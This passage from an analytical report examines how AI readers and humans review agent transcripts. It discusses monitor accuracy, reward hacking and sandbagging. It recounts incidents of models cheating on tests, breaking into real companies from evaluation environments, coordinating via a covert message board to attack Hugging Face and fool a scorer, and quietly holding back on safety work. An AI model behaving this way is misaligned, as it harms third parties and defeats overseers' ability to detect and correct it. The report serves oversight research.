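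An analyst following the seven steps decides what the analysis is for, collects the transcripts in a database, reads some of them, turns the general question into specific signals, builds a scanner, checks it against human judgement and uses the results. Dubois and colleagues expect people to skip the third step, reading the transcripts. They advise reading some from start to finish and choosing others for a reason, such as that the agent succeeded in suspiciously few steps and may have found a shortcut.

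Their worked example shows why people need to read transcripts before building a scanner. When models did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, readers found agents that declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The researchers searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed refusals in other wording. They then wrote an AI scanner with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and tested it on 400 samples. One researcher supplied the correct labels, on the grounds that a refusal is fairly objective. The scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases flagged, and 1 is perfect. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the scores for Claude Sonnet 4. The test still exposed a gap in the categories, because some models abandoned a task by claiming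 that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty.

The guidance also describes how AI readers go wrong. Some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it. Others report content that isn't in the transcript, so the analyst should make them cite the passage. AI readers also tend to overlook events in the middle of long texts, and some favour the output of models similar to themselves. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating the validation whenever the scanner's underlying model changes. They also recommend that people read transcripts the scanner did not flag, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. They list as open questions how many transcripts a validation needs and how fast scanners get worse as transcripts get longer.

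### How often AI readers and people agree

Refusals are easy to recognise, but AI monitors do less well on faults that matter more. METR (2025) built a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, of which contractors and staff read 2,690, to test how well AI monitors detected reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). METR judged that its staff had time to investigate false alarms on about 5% of clean runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

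Some of the misses were blatant. In one run, an agent asked to make a program faster instead altered the scoring script's clock, so the program seemed to take a thousandth of the time. The monitor's output was a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and a statement that the agent had not interfered with any timers. The monitor had been given the few lines of code that altered the clock, which were labelled a "performance trick".

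Three other papers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared an AI judge with three experts who scored the quality of an agent's work. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) made the same comparison with four experts, for runs in which several agents worked together. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), the AI reader labelled what an agent was doing at each step, such as planning or retrieving information.

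| Source | What the AI reader judged | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Whether the agent refused | One researcher, 400 samples | F1 of 0.998 |
| METR | Reward hacking | Staff and contractors | 87% caught, with 5% false alarms |
| METR | Sandbagging | Staff and contractors | 78% caught, with 5% false alarms |
| *ClawTrack* | Quality of work, four scores per turn | Three experts, 50 turns | Kappa of 0.85 |
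| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four aspects of joint work | Majority of four experts | Kappa of 0.51 to 0.73 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | Ten kinds of activity | One person, 56 steps | Kappa of 0.14 for reasoning, 0.22 for planning and 0.43 for retrieval |

The studies used different AI readers, so the type of judgement explains only part of the spread. The weakest result came from a small open model, and the 0.85 from Claude Opus 4.8. Human experts also disagree with one another. In *The Collaboration Tax*, agreement among the four experts on one aspect was only 0.398, while the AI judge's agreement with their majority was 0.707. *The Collaboration Tax* takes this as a sign that a majority vote evens out individual differences. That may be right, but when experts agree so little, matching their majority is weaker evidence that the AI reader is correct. In *ClawTrack*, agreement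 among the experts was 0.874, so their judgements are a much firmer standard for the AI judge.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

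METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval was so wide because several of the long tasks that determine the upper end of the curve then had no data. The estimate therefore varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the cheating attempts were counted.

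None of the three rules measures what METR wanted to know. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The 11.3-hour estimate also depends on how well METR's reviewers detected cheating. Any successful cheat they missed counts as an honest success and raises the estimate, and any honest success they wrongly flagged lowers it. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

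### What people still have to read

AI readers can restore much of the coverage that people have lost. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts of 12,000 words each, 1% of them contain cheating, and an AI reader performs as well as METR's best monitor did on reward hacking. It would flag 87 of the 100 transcripts with cheating and 495 of the 9,900 without, leaving people 582 to check. Reading those in full would take about 81 reader-days, compared with about 1,400 for all 10,000. Reading 582 transcripts chosen at random would take the same effort but find only about six of those with cheating, so the AI reader raises coverage of faulty transcripts in the catching formula from about 6% to 87%.

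The work of checking flags grows in proportion to the number of runs. With eight times as many runs, people would have 4,656 flags to check, and the 696 genuine ones alone would outnumber the original 582 flags. Better AI readers would raise fewer false alarms, but people would still have the genuine cases to check. Evaluators could instead check only a sample of the flags. That is enough to estimate how common cheating is, but they would then have to rely on the AI reader's unchecked flags to correct individual scores. They could also reduce the number of flags by changing the tests. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, which blocks the online shortcuts its reviewers had found. It also rewrote unclear task rules, which reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

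When cheating is rarer, most flags are false. If it occurs in 0.3% of runs, only 26 of about 525 flags are genuine, or one in twenty. The reviewer is then looking for rare targets, and Wolfe and colleagues' observers missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. The AI reader's justification and message numbers should help by showing the reviewer where to look. But a tired reviewer could also rely on them to accept or dismiss a flag without reading the surrounding passage.

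The amount of reading needed to test the AI reader on known cases does not depend on the number of runs. Labelling 400 transcripts of this length would take one person about 56 days, and the evaluator can reuse the labels when the scanner's model changes, as CAISI does. But Meridian Labs notes that analysts typically need a separate labelled set for each scanner, so the reading increases with the number of behaviours they want to detect. They also need fresh examples when newer models cheat in new ways, so the reading increases with the pace of releases too. An evaluator can plan for these increases more easily than for a rising number of runs.

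Finding enough real cases to label is harder. METR's collection drew on 21 models and contained only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. It had no natural examples of the most severe sandbagging, so METR instructed a model to underperform and edited the instructions out of its reasoning. The resulting cases were often obvious. METR warns that subtle sandbagging could look like the work of a weaker model and might be impossible for a person or an AI to detect from a single transcript. The 78% therefore provides little evidence about a model that hides its ability skilfully.

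People also have to read some of the transcripts that the AI reader passed as clean. In the example, 13 cheating runs are hidden among 9,418 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about three times in four. How much people must read depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. To show that the rate of missed cheating is below some limit, the rule of three gives a sample size that barely depends on the total number of transcripts. To show that the number of missed cases is below some limit, people have to read a fixed share of the transcripts. If they read a share f and ten cases are hidden, the chance of finding none is about (1 − f)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when f is 26%. Ruling out ten or more hidden cases with 95% confidence would take about 340 reader-days for the 10,000 runs and about 2,700 for 80,000, even if people recognise every case they see. Ruling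 out even a single case with the same confidence would mean reading 95% of the unflagged transcripts, which is almost as much reading as without an AI reader.

All of this assumes that misconduct leaves a trace that a reader could recognise. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Cleaner transcripts from later models could therefore mean better behaviour or better concealment. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish which, because that would require deep access to the developer's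 internal systems.

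## Incidents that Anthropic found late in its own records

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed several failures that its staff had missed for three days to eleven months. In most cases, the company had records that showed the fault, but nobody had checked them for it.

### Three intrusions in 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own Claude models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found intrusions into three real organisations, the earliest in April.

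All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks in test environments run by an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and broke into that company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it concluded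 that the target was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Neither those reviews nor Irregular's own checks revealed the intrusions. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

A person watching the runs would have had time to step in, since each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Before Mythos 5 could publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address. It thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. A reviewer would have had very little time to act after publication, because the 15 systems had already run the package by the time PyPI's security systems removed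 it about an hour later.

### What a random sample would have found

The three intrusions occurred in six of the 141,006 runs. If a reviewer had read 300 runs at random, the chance of missing any particular one of those six would have been 1 − 300/141,006, or about 0.9979. The chance of missing all six would have been about 0.9979⁶, leaving a 1.3% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 39% of the runs, or 55,000, found by solving (1 − f)⁶ = 0.05 for the share f. At 12,000 words per run, which is probably too low for runs this long, one person would need about 35 years to read them.

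Reviewers would have had to read about 137,000 runs, or 97% of the total, to have a 95% chance of catching all three intrusions, because two of the intrusions consisted of a single run each.

Anthropic's search took a day because it looked for one thing, and the company knew what that was from OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and internet access leaves traces that software can recognise, such as public IP addresses, so it could give the search to AI agents. It could have run the same search at any time after the first intrusion in April, and cost would not have been much of an obstacle. At the price AISI paid in 2025 to scan long transcripts for one statement, scanning 141,006 of them would cost about £47,000. An evaluator can afford many such searches, but only for problems it has thought to look for.

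Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose, relies partly on monitoring to reveal serious misbehaviour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic noticed these intrusions only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look, and asks whether it would notice the next ones. The three-month delay supports the objection, although Anthropic monitored ordinary internal work more extensively than tests.

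thezvi also describes all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access. Anthropic's claim is weaker, namely that the models "could have obtained" it in those runs. The difference matters because an open connection is much easier to find by sampling than an attack is. If even 1% of the runs had visibly reached the internet, a random 300 would have had a 95% chance of including one of them. Testing the connection before the first run would have been easier still.

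The one-day search in July was also incomplete. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff found a set that nobody had included in the search, from runs that also had internet access. It contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Nobody had noticed that intrusion for about seven months.

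Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the four known intrusions again, but no others as severe.

Finding the four known intrusions again is in effect a planted-fault test with only four faults. A scan that detected just 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty, so the result cannot rule out a detection rate that low. The evidence is weaker still if Anthropic designed the scan with these four cases in mind. After the wider search, a large number of similar intrusions is unlikely, but there could be one or two more.

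### Judging what the models wrote

Anthropic's first explanation of why the models had acted as they did in these runs was partly wrong. In July the company described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic took those statements largely at face value. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

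The revision came from experiments that involved much more than reading the transcript. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw about whether the environment was real. When that evidence was clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual tool results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

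The internal research model had looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped by itself. Anthropic used the same method to rerun it from points in the transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs. A reviewer who read only the original transcript would have thought the model more restrained than it usually was.

These runs belong at the fourth level of the working scale, where the reader cannot assume that the model describes its own work fairly. They differ in how much a careful reader could have caught. Opus 4.7's reasoning included a plain statement that its target was a real company, so anyone who opened one of those four transcripts would probably have raised the alarm. In the Mythos 5 run, a reader had to weigh an explicit and often repeated claim about the environment against the model's actions. Anthropic's staff had the transcript and knew what had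 happened, but still gave the claim too much weight at first.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so reviewers cannot tell from the transcripts whether these models would have stopped in a real one.

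Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded models partly for their chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's Risk Report, gives the share of affected training data as 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2% to 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at concealing illicit behaviour in tests where monitors could read its reasoning. This correlation is based on a handful of models that differ in many other ways, so it does not show that the accident caused the concealment.

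### The notebook

The same commentary describes an experiment in which Anthropic set several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to a monitor but makes a model trained on it misaligned. The agents worked on their own, shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring program. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the work mainly through the scores, the datasets and summaries.

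One agent raised the concern in its chain of thought that the task amounted to tuning data to get past safety monitoring. It acknowledged that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but still decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish the existing ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that several agents had abandoned part of the task.

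This was solely a failure of human review. The agents had written what they were doing in ordinary language, in a notebook that the researchers could open at any time. The researchers read none of it because they had chosen to supervise through the scores. The scores measured the datasets that the agents submitted, so they could not show what the agents had stopped trying to find.

Three days is short compared with the other cases, and the loss was a few days of research. Anthropic was more concerned that the agents had held back effort on safety work without anyone noticing promptly, and that the behaviour had spread from one agent to another. The Risk Report argues that a severe slowdown of safety research would become apparent at the project level, and that researchers remain sceptical of model output. thezvi accepts that researchers would probably catch deliberate underperformance over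 time, but doubts they would catch a model that merely lacks motivation.

The notebook case partly supports each side. A researcher did notice the slowdown, as the Risk Report would predict. But the explanation was easy to find only because the agents had written it down, and Anthropic warns that such problems will be much harder to trace if agents stop doing so. We also can't infer from one discovered case how many others went unnoticed. To notice slow progress, a researcher needs a fair idea of how fast the work should go, which becomes harder to judge as agents take over more of it.

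### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic runs automated filters, which it calls classifiers, to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon and to log what they flag for people to review. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic from outside contractors who give feedback on the models' answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says the gap covered about 50,000 people, whom only the contracting firms had vetted, and roughly 133 million exchanges.

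The cause was a single setting, originally meant for internal testing, that turned off both the blocking and the logging, so conversations that should have raised an alarm never reached a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the Risk Report, ahead of the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk, which got most of the press coverage.

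Reviewers could not have caught this by reading more carefully, because no flags from this traffic reached them. Someone could still have noticed the problem by counting flags for each source of traffic, since the count for this source would have been zero every month. Some of the contractors' conversations were red-teaming, so a working filter should have flagged this traffic regularly. Even a filter that raised one false alarm per million exchanges would have produced about 133 flags.

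*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends periodically feeding known violations into such filters and treating any that gets through as proof that the filter is broken. This is a planted-fault test like the airport's, but it needs far fewer faults, because one planted conversation is enough to reveal that a filter is switched off, provided it takes the same route as the contractors' conversations.

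Afterwards Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations it had retained. The model flagged 62 that were not red-teaming, and staff checked those by hand and found no concerning misuse. If each flagged conversation was a single exchange, staff read at most about one exchange in two million, so nearly all the assurance depends on Sonnet 5's detection rate. Anthropic also argues that real help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. If so, a dangerous user would have left many conversations, and the scan would be less likely to miss them all.

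Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were off. The report did not cover the contractors' traffic, and Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk for that period from "very low" to "low".

Sometimes Anthropic has no record to search. ai.rud.is describes an agent that an Anthropic employee gave an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents that carried out the task. One of those agents deleted many other jobs, and people found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. Without such records, the July search would have been impossible.

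In a letter of 2 September 2026, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not addressed his question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic may be unable to give a reliable number where it kept no logs.

### Fifty cases a week

Anthropic monitors most of its internal use of AI. The Risk Report describes two AI monitors that read internal traffic after the event. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, receives only the model's responses. The other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also receives the prompts, as well as everything the first monitor flags. ai.rud.is and thezvi both give the shares of traffic that the monitors read.

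| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Response only | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool calls from the most common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
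| All traffic | Prompt and response | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The low rates are less alarming than they look because they apply to single responses, and an agent's run contains many. If a monitor independently samples 0.2% of responses, it has an 18% chance of sampling at least one from a run of 100 steps and an 86% chance for a run of 1,000. Each sampled response comes with its prompt, which also contains earlier parts of the run. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text from agent software passes through the second monitor at some point.

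ai.rud.is also states that all the cybersecurity incidents occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's posts of July and August give no such figure. If it were right, the monitor would probably have received parts of at least some of the six runs, given how long they lasted, and would then have failed to recognise the fault. The August post suggests a simpler explanation, since Anthropic says there that its work on monitoring internal agents had missed evaluations, above all those run by third parties.

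Human readers see very little of this traffic. A second stage filters out common false alarms, summarises what is left and passes the most concerning cases to researchers, who review about 50 a week. Reading 50 cases of 12,000 words each would take about seven reader-days, so one or two people could do the work. The second stage makes this possible because it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. The researchers can't judge the faults that this stage removes, however carefully they read the rest.

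Fifty cases a week may well be enough if the monitors rank cases well, but that number doesn't show how many cases deserve review. If internal traffic grew eightfold and the researchers still reviewed 50, the pipeline would have to become eight times more selective, and the same 50 reviews would have to cover more of the true cases. In the wider search that followed the discovery of the fourth intrusion, the first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which people would need about 3,500 years to review at 50 a week.

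### More flags than reviewers could settle

Anthropic describes one case in which its reviewers fell behind. It trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks. A badly built environment can reward a model for cheating. The company had automated much of the vetting, but a person still had to decide each flagged case. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and faults were accumulating faster than people could remove or repair them.

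This is the condition in Naito's inequality, where the load exceeds the reviewers' capacity. But Anthropic could stop the inflow. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before further use. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend slowing the work down when the load passes a limit. Anthropic's account does not indicate that it had set such a limit in advance.

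Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The automated monitor had found these faults and a person had looked at them, so the problem was the reviewers' judgment rather than coverage. Anthropic does not say how often this happened or whether the backlog contributed, although a long queue gives reviewers an obvious reason to dismiss doubtful flags. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

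Wrong dismissals can have serious effects. As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The company suspects that flaws missed in its vetting contributed to the July incidents, but it has not identified a single cause.

### Anthropic's remedies

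Anthropic attributes the intrusions to a failure of operational security as well as to faults in the models. It had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, and neither company had verified that the environment was isolated. The open connection made the intrusions possible, and they went unnoticed for months because of the lack of thorough review. Fixing only the connection would have prevented these incidents, but Anthropic would have been just as slow to notice the next fault.

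Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is isolated. It has also asked them to check that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for other routes. Prompts should state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

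For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, people could in principle have found the intrusions by reading transcripts afterwards. Now the urgent decision is automated, and a person investigates the run after it has stopped. This can prevent harm, but only from actions that the classifier recognises.

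Anthropic tested several safeguards against the three intrusions it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the cyber filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The filters in its coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that read the chain of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 run, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July, so human reviewers may not be an independent check on these monitors. Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it tested the safeguards, so the good results are weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of fault.

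Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR may interview employees, who are free to share confidential information, and may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The wider access is valuable because the company missed the January intrusion in its first search due to the transcripts it chose to include.

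## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Anthropic searched its records in July because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and for several days nobody at OpenAI noticed what they were doing. Three outside investigators later tried to reconstruct the events from far more text than they could read.

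The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known vulnerability that it has to exploit to capture a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had caught cheating in its own tests in June.

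### From a message board to a break-in

On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber tests, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. They found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board.

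In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says that within four hours the agents could cheat on any task by working out its flag without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

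The agents attacked another company because they expected a review that did not exist. This is an extreme case of the fourth level on the working scale, in which a model that expects review shapes the work accordingly.

The times below come from METR and from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, 21:00 | The first agents in METR's data start work |
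| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares Hugging Face users' credentials, which it found online |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, and METR does not know why |
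| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to the intrusion |

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the attack when it disclosed it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored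 on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

### What OpenAI's staff had seen

OpenAI's staff had seen much of this behaviour before the break-in. Around 26 May, more than six weeks earlier, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

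On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable routes it had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again about three hours after the first agents in METR's data started work.

OpenAI's responders identified the message board on 27 June. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. The approval to restart was in effect a sign-off, and it was apparently given without this information.

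Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The decision of 27 June is only partly defensible. Models often cheat on tests, and these agents had not yet attacked another company, but the responders already knew that the agents were getting around the limits of their environment, which is more serious than a wrong score.

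OpenAI's report does not mention anyone looking at the new runs between 7 and 13 July. The company had mainly monitored the chain of thought of its internal coding agents. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article from a Spanish-language technology site, reports that OpenAI admitted its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in these tests.

A person who opened the right transcript would have easily understood it. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. In all the transcripts, METR found three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents alerted one.

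Random sampling would also have worked better here than at Anthropic, where six of 141,006 runs contained an intrusion. If OpenAI started 30,000 agents, about 4% of them had used the message board by 13 July, and a random sample of 74 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from those agents. An early warning would have taken much more reading, because only 53 agents had posted on the main board three hours after it opened. A reviewer would then have needed about 1,700 transcripts for the same chance.

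### The pace of the attack

The alert of 19 July came almost eight days after the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

Even a reviewer who checked the transcripts every morning would have struggled to keep up. The agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their board 26 minutes after the server first leaked internal data. They ran their first command 11 and a half hours after the leak, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters. In San Francisco, where OpenAI is headquartered, the leak happened at 9:38 on a Friday evening and the first command ran at 9:07 on Saturday morning.

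The alert came on Sunday 19 July, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, which is fairly quick for an investigation that starts with an unexplained alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster and created a new administrator account. The first of these events in OpenAI's timeline came two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a response within two hours would have prevented them all.

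Human review therefore failed differently at each stage. In June the responders saw the behaviour but misjudged it. Between 7 and 13 July nobody was monitoring the tests, and on 19 July the response was too slow. A faster response would not have helped Hugging Face unless someone had also been monitoring the tests.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

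Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person would need about 11,000 six-hour days, or roughly 50 working years, to read them all. The three investigators had 18 person-days on site, enough time to read two transcripts of that length.

The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents ran twelve searches through the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. They then followed up the results and picked out passages for the investigators to read.

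Using AI analysts solved the problem of coverage but left the investigators with more text than they could check. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. At 400 words a page, one person would need almost five days to read a thousand pages, before checking any of it. For several of the searches, the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysts' output.

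### How METR checked its AI analysts

METR says its AI analysts were often unreliable and had much worse judgement than human researchers. It checked their work in several ways.

The most valuable check tested whether the data were complete. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst found authors for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then used a simple text search to find agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

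In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI analyst traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set. METR concludes that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because one untraced message in 100 is also compatible with a share of about 95%. Many transcripts also lack some of the agent's activity, and METR puts the share it could see at a little over 90%.

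The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as an agent checking the date on its computer. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates for those were within a few minutes. In a larger test, the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

The investigators also read passages themselves and found serious mistakes. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested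 that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

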